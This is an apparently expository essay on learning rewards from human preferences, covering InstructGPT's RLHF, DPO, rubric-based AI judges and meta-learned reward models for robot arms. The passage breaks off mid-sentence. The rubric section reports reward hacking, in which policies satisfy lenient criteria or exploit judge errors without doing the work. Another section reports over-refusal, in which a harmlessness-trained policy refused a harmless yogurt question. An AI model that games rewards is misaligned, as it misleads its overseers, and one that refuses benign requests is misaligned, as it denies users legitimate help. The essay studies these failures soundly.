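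Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model trained on, and it preserves variety, since a policy that only maximised reward could settle on one high-scoring answer. When the penalty was weak enough, people liked the summaries less even as the predicted reward rose. But the penalty applies equally to good and bad changes, so if B really is more helpful, a $\beta$ of 0.1 prevents the policy from learning it.

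The penalty also did not stop reinforcement learning from making the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Raising $\beta$ never fully restored their scores. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by mixing in some of the original training on predicting internet text, though the largest model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

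### What the rankings achieved

Labellers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

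The small model was better at doing what people asked, which the larger GPT-3 had never learned to do, but it did not know more. The researchers checked two ways the comparison could have favoured InstructGPT. The judges might have rewarded a style they had taught it, but labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts came from people already using early versions of InstructGPT, but prompts written for GPT-3 gave similar results.

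Training on human rankings also worked better than training on existing sets of language tasks. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 trained on FLAN 78% of the time, and to one trained on T0 79% of the time. FLAN and T0 are large sets of these tasks with instructions, mostly ones that a program can mark, such as classification. By the labellers' count, classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

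Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the feedback. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it generated a list of factors and a claim that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspect that the reward model learned to reward hedging in general. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT generated several theories. Few training prompts contained a false premise, so the rankings did little to train it to question one.

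### What agreement between raters implies

The labellers who ranked responses for InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups and trained reward models on the rankings from four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out.

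A reward model can predict people better than they predict each other, so this one had not necessarily reached a ceiling when it did about equally well. An agreement rate of 73% between labellers is compatible with quite different ceilings. Suppose that on every pair, 84% of labellers would choose one response and 16% the other. Two labellers picked at random then agree with probability $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 = 0.73$, but a reward model that always predicts the majority choice is right about a single labeller 84% of the time.

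If labellers are instead unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they still agree about 73% of the time, because they agree on half of the split pairs by chance. No reward model can exceed 73% accuracy in this case, since on average it can match only half of the labels on the split pairs. Real comparisons presumably fall between these two cases, so the best possible accuracy for a reward model that isn't given the labeller's identity is between 73% and 84%. InstructGPT's reward model reached 72.4%, which may have been close to the best possible accuracy or more than ten points below it. Several labels for every pair would help to show which, but OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons to save money.

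Agreement also depends on which pairs people see. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, asked volunteers to compare summaries from different systems. The volunteers agreed with each other 65% of the time when both systems were good, and 87% of the time when one system chose its words much more randomly than the other. A reward model with 72% accuracy would be good on the first set of pairs and poor on the second, so comparing two reward models' accuracies tells us little unless both were measured on the same pairs.

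An average can also hide a consistent error. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether their larger reward model scored the edited version higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as a separate group of people preferred it (84.1%). When the edits made the summary shorter, however, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. This bias towards longer summaries matters more than its small effect on overall accuracy suggests, because a policy can easily change the length of its summaries.

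Collecting more comparisons improves the reward model's accuracy slowly. In the summarisation project, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by 1.8. If the trend for comparisons continued, gaining another five points would require more than 20 times as many.

### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning is the most awkward of InstructGPT's three stages to run, because it needs several large networks at once and has to generate new text throughout training. For the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser, it took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

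The derivation starts from the point at which training with the KL penalty would stop. In the coffee-stain example with the weak penalty, training makes response B more probable. This increases B's log ratio and therefore its cost, which reduces its advantage over A. Training has nothing left to gain when every response to the prompt has the same net reward:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = c(x)$$

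Here $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy, and $c(x)$ is a number that depends on the prompt but not on the response. Moving the logarithm to the other side gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Calculating $c(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels. DPO therefore keeps the loss that normally trains a reward model and replaces the reward model's output with $\beta$ times the log ratio:

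$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \ell_{\text{chosen}} - \beta\, \ell_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

Here $\ell_{\text{chosen}}$ and $\ell_{\text{rejected}}$ are the log ratios of the response the person chose and the one they rejected. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log ratios are 0, the predicted chance of the person's choice is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the log ratio after some training is 3 for the chosen response and −2 for the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implied rewards are 0.3 and −0.2. The gap of 0.5 gives the person's choice a probability of 62%, and the loss falls to 0.47.

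Anyone who has both the trained policy and the reference model can therefore still calculate the reward for any response, up to a constant for the prompt. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this. The implied reward also inherits biases in the comparisons, such as labellers' preference for hedging or long answers, just as an explicit reward would. The KL penalty remains too, through the division of the policy's probabilities by the reference model's.

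In a test on the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's beat them 57% of the time. When people compared the two systems directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, so these results alone do not show whether DPO would do as well at larger sizes.

DPO is simpler than PPO, but in its basic form it trains only on a fixed set of labelled pairs. PPO generates new responses and scores them as the policy changes, including responses to prompts that nobody has labelled. Rafailov and colleagues found that their DPO policy still did better than PPO on news articles, a type of text it had not been trained on, but they regarded this as only early evidence.

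### What human feedback does now

Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most companies that provide language models still depend heavily on RLHF, though they disclose little about how they use it. Google (2026) lists human-preference, instruction-tuning and reinforcement learning data among the data used in the later training of its Gemini models, but the list doesn't show how much each contributes. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, from December 2025, scored the company zero on disclosing how it acquires data. Any account of how the leading laboratories balance human and automatic feedback is therefore partly guesswork.

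In mathematics and programming, a program can often provide the reward by comparing an answer with a known solution or running code against a set of tests. The main limit of such verifiable rewards, described in *RubricHub* (2026), is that they need a task with a clear right answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even when a task has one, developers may also want to reward style, consistency or a suitable length, which a correctness check does not measure.

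For other tasks, an AI model can take the labeller's place. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a language model makes thousands of comparisons between responses, using principles that people wrote. Anthropic still trains its assistants towards a written constitution. According to its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, the later stages of training aimed to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in that document.

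Rubrics extend the same idea to single prompts. A rubric for a medical question might award points for naming the symptoms that need urgent care and deduct them for recommending an unsafe dose. An AI judge checks each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the results. People can read the standard in a rubric, which they can't do with a reward model trained on comparisons, but the reward is only as reliable as the judge and the rubric.

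People still supply preferences that are hard to put into words. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes how customers can train Gemini on pairs of responses to capture such preferences. Human comparisons can also train the system that writes the rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), people compare long research reports, and a rubric-writing model is rewarded when its rubric gives the preferred report a higher score. Two other rewards, for correct format and general quality, don't come directly from human judgement.

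People also correct the criteria. *RUBAS* (2026) compares rubrics revised by people with those written by GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and a large Qwen model, on tasks that test the safety of AI agents. The human versions were generally stricter, apparently because the revisions tightened items that were vague or too lenient. This bears on the common assumption, noted in *JudgmentBench* (2026), that rubrics generated from reference answers are about as informative as those written by experts. A lenient item does little harm when grading a finished model, but during training a policy can learn to satisfy it without doing the work.

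Humans also check the AI judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats human annotation as the most rigorous measure of quality, but as too slow and expensive to use throughout training. Two of the researchers instead graded responses from 24 randomly chosen points in their training runs. Their scores differed from the AI judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sample was small, and the graders had a stake in the result.

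*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that its strongest AI judges agreed with human graders in medicine and science about as well as human graders agree with each other. It still treats those judges as a better reference rather than as the truth. This caution seems right, because agreement with people has the same limits as it did for InstructGPT's reward model. An AI judge can match the average human grader and still make a consistent error that the model being trained learns to exploit.

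Finally, people look for failures that no existing reward covers. Anthropic reports that it employs crowd workers to choose between responses, evaluate safety, and do adversarial testing, in which they try to make the model misbehave.

### One reward model for many prompts

InstructGPT's reward model already reused human feedback on a large scale. People ranked responses to 33,000 prompts, and the reward model then scored 256,000 new responses without further human rankings. This works because much of what makes an answer good, such as following the instruction or not inventing facts, is the same across prompts. The summarisation reward model had trained only on Reddit posts, but on summaries of news articles it matched labellers' preferences 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%).

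Reuse fails when a lesson from some prompts doesn't apply to others. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a reward model for harmlessness that had learned to reward refusals. Policies trained mainly on it refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt, and it gave these refusals high scores. A second harmlessness model, not used to train the policies, penalised them. More varied training prompts could correct this kind of mistake, because the objective stays the same and the reward model is only wrong about where it applies.

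A change of objective is a different problem, because the reward model's input doesn't include the objective. InstructGPT's labellers had instructions to put helpfulness first when ranking responses for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Which of two responses to a prompt ranked higher could therefore depend on the instructions. The reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so it returns the same score in both cases. More prompts labelled under the old instructions would only reinforce the old ranking. The same problem arises when two users want different things from one prompt.

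*RLBFF* (2025), from NVIDIA, trains a reward model to judge whether a response satisfies a written principle, such as "the code is readable". A developer can then change the objective by changing the principle, without collecting new labels, but only if the objective can be put into words.

The alternative is to infer the new standard from a few new comparisons. An ordinary reward model can be trained further on them, but its earlier training has not prepared it to learn a different objective from so little data. Meta-learning provides that preparation by training the reward model on many objectives instead of one. Stiennon and colleagues suggested in 2020 that training to predict feedback across many tasks might reduce the number of labels needed, but their reward model learned only one standard for a good summary.

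## A robot arm whose reward model was trained on earlier tasks

PEBBLE used 25,000 comparisons to teach a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, and those comparisons would not have helped the arm learn to close a window. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) trained one reward model on comparisons from ten tasks, then adapted it to new tasks with about a twentieth of the comparisons that PEBBLE needed.

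Other researchers had already applied meta-learning to goals and rewards, but with different kinds of data. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) trained a network to estimate from a camera image whether a robot had finished its task. After training on successes and failures from many tasks, the network could learn a new goal, such as a fork lying to the right of a plate, from five pictures of success. The estimated probability of success served as the reward, but only when it passed a threshold, because the network sometimes gave failures a high score.

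Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used demonstrations of earlier tasks to learn which rewards were likely in a new task before seeing any demonstrations of it. They then used one or a few demonstrations of the new task to infer what the earlier tasks had left uncertain about its reward.

Comparisons need no demonstrator, and they can express goals that a picture of the end result can't, such as how fast a robot should run. Hejna and Sadigh tested this on a simulated cheetah that had to run at a set speed. Their method, using 200 comparisons, learned faster and ended up performing better than a method that learned from 200 examples of success from an expert runner. When the examples had the right speed but arbitrary joint positions, the example-based method failed completely.

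### Training a reward model to adapt

Hejna and Sadigh used MAML, which learns starting parameters from which a model can adapt quickly. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the method for any model that learns by gradient descent. MAML has two nested loops.

The inner loop rehearses what will later happen on a new task. It takes the current starting parameters $\psi$, draws some comparisons from one earlier task $i$, and takes a gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss $L_i$:

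$$\psi_i' = \psi - \alpha \nabla L_i(\psi)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the inner step size and $\psi_i'$ are the adapted parameters. The outer loop measures the loss of the adapted parameters on other comparisons from the same task. It then changes the starting parameters to reduce that loss, added up over several tasks:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \eta\, \nabla_{\psi} \sum_i L_i(\psi_i')$$

Here $\eta$ is the outer step size. Starting parameters can be good even if they predict badly, because only the predictions after adaptation matter. The outer gradient has to pass through the inner step, since changing $\psi$ also changes the direction and size of that step. This requires second derivatives, so each update takes more computation than one in ordinary training.

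Hejna and Sadigh trained the reward model on four tasks at a time, using 32 comparisons for each inner step and 32 more to test the result. They also learned the inner step size during training.

### One comparison, worked through

Suppose a reward model scores clips on two features, "hand near object" and "object moves right", and multiplies each by a weight. In every earlier task, the better clips had the hand near the object. Half the tasks required pushing the object right, and half required pushing it left. Meta-training could then settle on a starting weight of 2 for "hand near object" and 0 for "object moves right".

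The first weight is positive because having the hand near the object was good in every task. The second is 0 because that is the best starting point for adapting to either pushing direction. With an inner step size of 2, one correct comparison moves the second weight from 0 to 1 in a right-pushing task and to −1 in a left-pushing one, and the loss on a similar comparison is then 0.31 in both. If the second weight started at 1, it would end at 1.54 in the right-pushing task and −0.46 in the left-pushing one. The average loss would then be 0.34, because the loss would fall less in the right-pushing task than it would rise in the left-pushing one.

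Now a person wants the robot to push a new object to the right. They see two clips in which the hand is near the object, but the object moves right in only one of them, and they choose that clip. The features of the two clips differ by (0, 1). The starting weights give both clips the same score, so the predicted chance of the person's choice is 50%. The gradient step adds the step size, times the probability given to the rejected clip, times the difference in features:

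$$(2, 0) + 2 \times 0.5 \times (0, 1) = (2, 1)$$

The table compares this with a model that starts from scratch, and with what happens if the person presses the wrong key.

| Starting weights | Answer | New weights | Behaviour with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | Correct | (2, 1) | Go to the object and push it right |
| (0, 0) | Correct | (0, 1) | Move the object right, with no reward for reaching it |
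| (2, 0) | Wrong | (2, −1) | Go to the object and push it left |

The reward model trained from scratch has learned the same thing about direction. But it gives the robot no reward while the arm is moving through the air, so the robot has to hit the object by chance before the reward can guide it. The model that started from the meta-trained weights gives a reward of 2 when the hand reaches the object, and it didn't have to be taught this in the new task.

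A wrong answer does not change the first weight but reverses the second. The earlier tasks showed that the hand should be near the object, but they contain no evidence about which way this person wants it to go, so nothing corrects the mistake. Hejna and Sadigh found something similar when they moved from simulated labels to people, and noted that adapting from a handful of answers increases sensitivity to errors.

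Ordinary training on the pooled comparisons would also give a positive first weight and a second weight of 0, so this example is too simple to show what MAML adds. In a neural network, the features are also learned. The outer loop can shape them so that a small step changes the preferred direction without disturbing the rest of the reward, which ordinary training doesn't optimize for.

*Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) uses two nested loops within a single task, without drawing on earlier tasks. The inner loop trains the policy and a Q-function, a network that predicts the total future reward after an action. The outer loop adjusts the reward model so that the Q-function's predictions match people's comparisons. This makes better use of a small set of comparisons, but each new task must still be learned from scratch.

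### Starting again whenever labels arrive

Training on a new task works much as it does in PEBBLE. Questions usually come in batches of about 8 to 20, mostly about clips on which the system's three reward models disagree.

The difference is that, after the answers come in, the system throws away the adapted reward model, goes back to the meta-trained parameters, and adapts them to all the labels collected so far. It takes up to 40 gradient steps and stops once the model predicts 95% of the labels correctly. If the model doesn't reach 95% in those steps, the system switches to an ordinary training algorithm.

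The two-feature model shows why this could matter. Suppose the first answer is wrong and the second, about a similar pair, is correct. Adapting from (2, 0) to both answers at once leaves the weights at (2, 0), because the answers cancel out. If the system instead continues from (2, −1), the weights it reached after the first answer, one step on both answers moves them only to about (2, −0.54), which still favours pushing left. More steps would remove the difference in such a simple model. But a neural network trained on a few dozen labels can end up with quite different weights depending on where it starts, and MAML has prepared it to adapt from only one starting point.

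Hejna and Sadigh tested a version that starts from the meta-trained parameters but then continues with ordinary updates, without resetting. On the robot arm tasks, it generally did better than PEBBLE and worse than the full method. They conclude that returning to the starting parameters is important. However, the two versions also used different training algorithms, so the test doesn't show how much of the gap comes from resetting alone. On the running cheetah, the version without resetting was slightly worse than the full method, and only under two of three question schedules.

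### A twentieth of the labels

The main tests used Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot arm tasks. Hejna and Sadigh trained the reward model on ten tasks, then tested it on six others: closing a window, closing a door, unlocking a door, pressing a button, opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. The labels came from a program that had access to the true reward. It provided 200 labels each for closing a window and closing a door, 1,000 for opening a drawer, and 2,500 for sweeping.

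With Hejna and Sadigh's method, the robot eventually did as well as one trained on the true reward on every task except the button, and it solved most of the tasks nearly every time. PEBBLE learned almost nothing useful from the same number of labels, and with 20 times as many it only matched their method. On three of the tasks, including sweeping, halving the number of labels again made little difference to their method's performance.

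PEBBLE ran without its usual initial exploration phase, which the researchers say helps little on robot arms. Skipping it may have put PEBBLE at some disadvantage, but hardly enough to explain a 20-fold difference.

The cheetah results are similar. The reward model was trained on ten target speeds from 0.25 to 2.75 metres per second, and the new target was 1.5. Around 100 comparisons were enough, while PEBBLE still fell far short with 1,000. This kind of transfer is easy, though, because the labels only have to identify one number, as with the hidden point on the circle, and here that number is in the middle of the training range.

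### Trials with people

A person can realistically give 200 labels, and Hejna and Sadigh also ran trials with human answers. One person, who knew the method and the benchmarks well, trained robots on four tasks. The two simple tasks were moving a point to a hidden goal (36 questions) and moving a two-jointed arm to a hidden goal (48). The other two were closing a window (64) and closing a door (100). The person trained four policies side by side, two with each method, and all the questions for one task took between 22 minutes and an hour, including waiting.

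The first difficulty was that many questions were nearly impossible to answer. Pairs on which the reward models disagree often show arm positions so similar that a person can't tell which is better. The researchers therefore let people skip questions, though each skip still used up part of the budget, and chose more of the pairs at random.

Meta-training also made the questions easier. On the robot arm tasks, the person skipped fewer questions and gave fewer wrong answers with the meta-trained reward model than with PEBBLE. In one of the last questions in the window task, the person had to choose between a closed window and an open one, while PEBBLE's question at the same stage showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. The reward model had learned from earlier tasks to give higher reward for contact with objects, so the clips differed in ways the person could judge. Meta-training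 therefore reduced the number of labels needed and also improved their quality, which simulated labels could not have revealed.

The researchers then had three more people, all familiar with robot learning, train the two-jointed arm. For all four people, the meta-trained reward model led to better results than PEBBLE did. Performance began to fall when a person's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time. That threshold is a rough estimate because it comes from only four people, but people's answers can fall below it. The students who taught Hopper a backflip in Cheng and colleagues' experiment agreed with the handwritten reward only about 60% of the time.

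### The real arm

Hejna and Sadigh also tried the method on a Franka Panda, a robot arm common in research laboratories. The arm had to reach a target or push a block to one, and only the learned reward indicated where the target was. They trained the policies in simulation from simulated labels, 200 for reaching and 2,000 for pushing, and then ran them on the real arm. The table gives the average final distance from the target.

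| Task | Meta-trained reward model | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reach, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Reach, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Push block, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Push block, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

The meta-trained reward model kept its advantage over PEBBLE on the real robot, doing better on all four goals. But none of the averages met the threshold for success, which was ending within 2.5 cm of the goal when reaching and 5 cm when pushing, so the experiment doesn't show that 200 labels are enough to make a robot accurate. On the first pushing goal, the results also varied greatly from run to run. Part of the error comes from differences between the simulation and the real world. For example, the cameras located the block less accurately on one side of the table.

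### What the saving leaves out

The factor of 20 applies only to labels on the new task. Hejna and Sadigh also generated 1.5 million comparisons for the ten earlier tasks. They created 25 variations of each task, with objects in different places, and generated 6,000 comparisons per variation.

At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, people would need between 1,250 and 2,100 hours to supply 1.5 million comparisons. The six new tasks together used 4,900 labels, where PEBBLE would have used 98,000, a saving of about 15,500 labels per task. If people had to label the meta-training data too, meta-training would reduce the total number of labels only after nearly 100 new tasks. The researchers did not look for the minimum number of meta-training comparisons, so far fewer might have been enough.

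In the experiments, a program computed the labels for the earlier tasks from the reward functions that come with Meta-World, using behaviour from scripts that could already perform those tasks. This approach is reasonable for a laboratory or factory that has several robot skills working and wants another. It is less helpful if all the tasks are like scrambling eggs, because nobody can write rewards for the earlier tasks either. All the tasks must also share the same robot and the same description of its surroundings.

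Hejna and Sadigh suggest, but did not test, a way to obtain labels without reward functions. When labelling behaviour for task A, they would count the behaviour of a robot that can already perform A as better than that of a robot performing task B. This requires trained policies instead of written rewards, and the labels would be cruder, since nearly any attempt at the right task beats an attempt at the wrong one.

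*PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) argues that needing 1.5 million earlier labels makes the method impractical in many settings. PEARL copies labels from a single earlier task and uses none on the new one. It measures how similar the clips within each task are to one another, then matches the clips of the two tasks so that similar clips in one correspond to similar clips in the other. A pair of clips from the new task inherits the label of the pair it matches, or a weighted average if it matches several. Some copied labels are wrong, so PEARL's reward model also estimates how uncertain each reward is. PEARL requires much less labelling, but it assumes that the two tasks have the same structure instead of asking a person to judge the new one. If the structures differ, there are no human labels on the new task to correct the result.

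### When earlier tasks mislead

A prior from earlier tasks can also rule out good solutions. When people trained the arm to close a window, PEBBLE failed completely, but it made real progress on closing a door. Hejna and Sadigh think it did better on the door because a robot can close one by slamming its arm into it. Their own reward model encouraged the robot to take hold of the handle first. They say pre-training kept the reward model too close to what it had learned before.

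In the two-feature model, "hand near object" could stand for "hand near handle". The weight of 2 then rewards something the person never asked for. A single comparison could almost remove this reward. If two clips differ only in whether the hand is near the handle, and the person prefers the one where it isn't, one step reduces the weight from 2 to about 0.24, because the model gave that choice a low probability. But the reward keeps the robot's hand at the handle, so the robot rarely produces the clips needed for this correction. Adding some questions about random or deliberately varied behaviour might help, though it would use up part of a small budget of questions.

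Slamming a door may also be a bad solution that the benchmark accepts. In a real kitchen, most people would probably prefer that the robot use the handle. A prior learned from earlier tasks includes habits that nobody wrote into the new task's reward, and whether a habit is a mistake or common sense depends on what the person wants.

Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better than adapting the reward model when a new task is very different from the earlier ones, but they report no test of this. All six of their new tasks, like the ten earlier ones, involved a robot arm moving an object on or near a table. The experiments therefore show that the method works on similar tasks, but not how different a new task can be before the method stops working well, or how a user would notice that a task was too different.

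### Keeping an old reward while adding a preference

Some later methods need fewer labels because they change less of the reward model. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) starts with a robot that can already do a task and teaches it a style, such as approaching a drawer from the right when closing it. When the researchers retrained the whole reward model on 200 comparisons about style, it gave high rewards in a narrow range of situations and lost much of what it had learned before, which they call catastrophic reward forgetting. A robot trained on this model avoided the left side of the drawer but could push the table instead of closing the drawer.

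FLoRA freezes the old reward model and adds a small correction to each layer. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, so it has far fewer adjustable numbers than the layer. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, while a correction of rank 16, the size used in the tests, has 8,192.

In tests with 20 to 400 simulated labels, about 10% of them wrong, FLoRA kept more of the original skill than ordinary retraining did on all six tasks, but it did not always learn the new style better. With 200 labels on closing a drawer, FLoRA scored 3,576 on the original task and −94 on style, while retraining scored 2,971 and −18 (higher is better for both). With 400 labels, FLoRA scored higher on both. With the smallest numbers of labels, retraining learned the style better on three of the six tasks. Protecting the old reward apparently makes the new preference harder to learn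 from so few labels, much as the learned prior did with the door.

A real four-legged robot had to follow a person while staying on one side. It completed 65% of 20 runs with FLoRA, compared with 10% with retraining. Marta and colleagues describe retraining as similar to Hejna and Sadigh's approach, but their version starts from a reward model that learned a single task in the ordinary way, so its failures are weak evidence about a model that MAML has prepared to adapt. FLoRA also solves an easier problem, because it starts from a reward already trained for the task, and the labels used for that training aren't counted in the budget either.

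### Labels from models that have seen the world

A vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text, can also provide knowledge about new tasks. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) used such a model to compare clips by measuring how well the images in each matched a description like "open the door". A filter based on RIME then sorted the answers, but it sent some of the doubtful ones to a person instead of ignoring them all.

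On five Meta-World tasks, this method, PrefVLM, performed as well with 1,000 human labels as PEBBLE did with 2,000. The labels also improved the vision-language model, and the improvement carried over to related tasks. After the model had been adapted to closing a door, learning to close a drawer took only 500 human labels. Without any human labels, PrefVLM failed even with the filter, because the filter had no roughly correct reward model to start from.

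More recent work has replaced the human labels with labels from a vision-language model. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached an average success rate of about 88% on six Meta-World tasks, compared with 65% for an earlier method that also used such a model. Three changes made the labels more useful. The model describes each clip separately before comparing the two, because it mixed them up when given both at once. It can leave a pair unlabeled, and a small network learns to predict when this will happen, so the system avoids pairs that look alike. The model also writes a rough starting reward in code, based on measurable distances, which brings the robot's hand to the object before the comparisons take over.

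That starting reward serves the same purpose as the weight of 2 in the worked example, but it comes from a written description of the task instead of other robot tasks. SPEAR also learned three tasks on a real two-armed robot. Its success rate on pressing a button from above was only 58%, so some tasks still need more than the model's visual input and descriptions provide.

The comparisons can also come from recordings whose outcome is already known. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. They produced comparisons by rule, without new human judgements. The rules rank a successful demonstration above a failed attempt, a video of the requested task above one of a different task, and a video played forwards above the same video with part of it reversed. In scenes outside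 the training data, robots trained with the model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as with the best alternative. Here too, people did much of the work earlier, by demonstrating tasks and recording which attempts succeeded.

### Learning the robot's world before any task

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* needs no earlier tasks or labels. Its method first trains on recordings of a robot moving around without a goal. It learns to predict which situations each action will lead to, and to summarise each situation as a list of numbers. It also learns a policy that takes a task embedding $z$, a list of the same length that specifies which situations to seek out.

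Comparisons then only have to find $z$. If $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the average summaries of two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A is roughly

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(z \cdot (b_A - b_B)\big)$$

This has the same form as the two-feature example, with $z$ as the weights. There are now typically a few hundred features, learned in training without anyone naming "hand near object" or labelling a clip. As long as the features stay fixed, the search for $z$ can't get stuck in a false minimum, as training a neural network can.

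On simulated four-legged robots, reducing the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%. But finding $z$ alone was often not enough. On a two-legged walker, the average score was 533 with fixed features and 763 when the features were also adjusted using the comparisons. The features come from predicting movement in general, so they may not include the distinctions that matter to a particular person.

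The method replaces some labels with recorded experience, which must cover whatever the person might want. In one test, a point had to reach a goal in one of four corners. With 2,000 comparisons for each goal, the fully trained system scored 927 for the top left corner but only 6 for the bottom right, which rarely appeared in the recordings.

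## Identifying a new task from ten unreliable answers

Even with meta-training, Hejna and Sadigh allowed 200 simulated comparisons for closing a window, because their method uses the answers to adjust a whole neural network. *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number of questions to ten. Its method, ANOLE (Adaptation with Noisy OracLE), does no training on the new task. It starts with a policy that can already perform a family of related tasks and uses the answers only to work out which task the person wants.

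At the 2017 contractors' speed, ten answers take less than a minute. But random mistakes hardly cancel out among so few answers, so Ren and colleagues designed the questions assuming that some answers would be wrong.

### One policy for a family of tasks

ANOLE builds on PEARL, which is unrelated to the label-copying method of the same name in the previous section. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) designed the PEARL that ANOLE uses for meta-reinforcement learning in which the agent receives rewards on the new task too, and described it in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*.

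PEARL trains a single policy for the whole family of tasks, such as running at different speeds. Along with the robot's state, the policy receives a task embedding $z$, a short list of numbers that represents the task. Changing $z$ changes what the robot does, so adapting to a new task only requires finding the right $z$.

A second network, the inference network, estimates $z$ from the robot's experience. The experience consists of records, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. For each record $c_n$, the network outputs a bell curve over possible embeddings, and PEARL multiplies the curves together:

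$$q(z \mid c) \propto \prod_{n} \mathcal{N}\big(z;\ \mu(c_n),\ \sigma^2(c_n)\big)$$

Suppose $z$ were just the target speed, and one record gave an estimate of 1.4 metres per second and another 1.6, with equal uncertainty. The product of the two curves would be centred at 1.5, with half the variance of either. Further records would narrow it more.

PEARL starts a new task with no records. It draws a random $z$ from the range that the training tasks covered and acts for a whole run as if that $z$ described the task. It then adds the run to its records, updates its estimate, and draws again, so each run tests a guess. In one experiment, a simulated point had to find a goal on a semicircle and received a reward only when it came close. PEARL began to adapt after about five runs. A version that used a single best estimate of $z$ instead of a distribution failed because it could not explore effectively.

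PEARL also needed 20 to 100 times less experience in meta-training than earlier methods, because it trains the policy on everything the agent has recorded. It trains the inference network only on recent records, because on a new task that network will receive records of the current policy's behaviour. Training it on much older records made it noticeably worse.

PEARL needs rewards to adapt to a new task. In the task families that ANOLE addresses, the robot and the physics stay the same, and only the reward differs between tasks. A robot that runs at 2 metres per second passes through the same states whether the person wants it to run at 1 or 3, so without the rewards, the records contain no information about which task the person wants. In the main tests, PEARL adapted using two runs of 200 steps each. A simulator can easily produce those 400 rewards, but a person at home can't be expected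 to provide them.

### A short list of candidates

ANOLE keeps PEARL's policy and task embeddings but replaces the inference network with a search. During meta-training, it learns a bell curve of suitable embeddings for each training task. It also trains a preference predictor, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict how someone who wants task $z$ would compare two clips:

$$P(A \succ B \mid z) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{A} g(s,a;z) - \sum_{B} g(s,a;z)\Big)$$

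The network $g$ works like a reward model that takes the task as an extra input, and its training labels come from the simulator's rewards for the training tasks. Its parameters stay fixed on the new task. The procedure for a new task is as follows:

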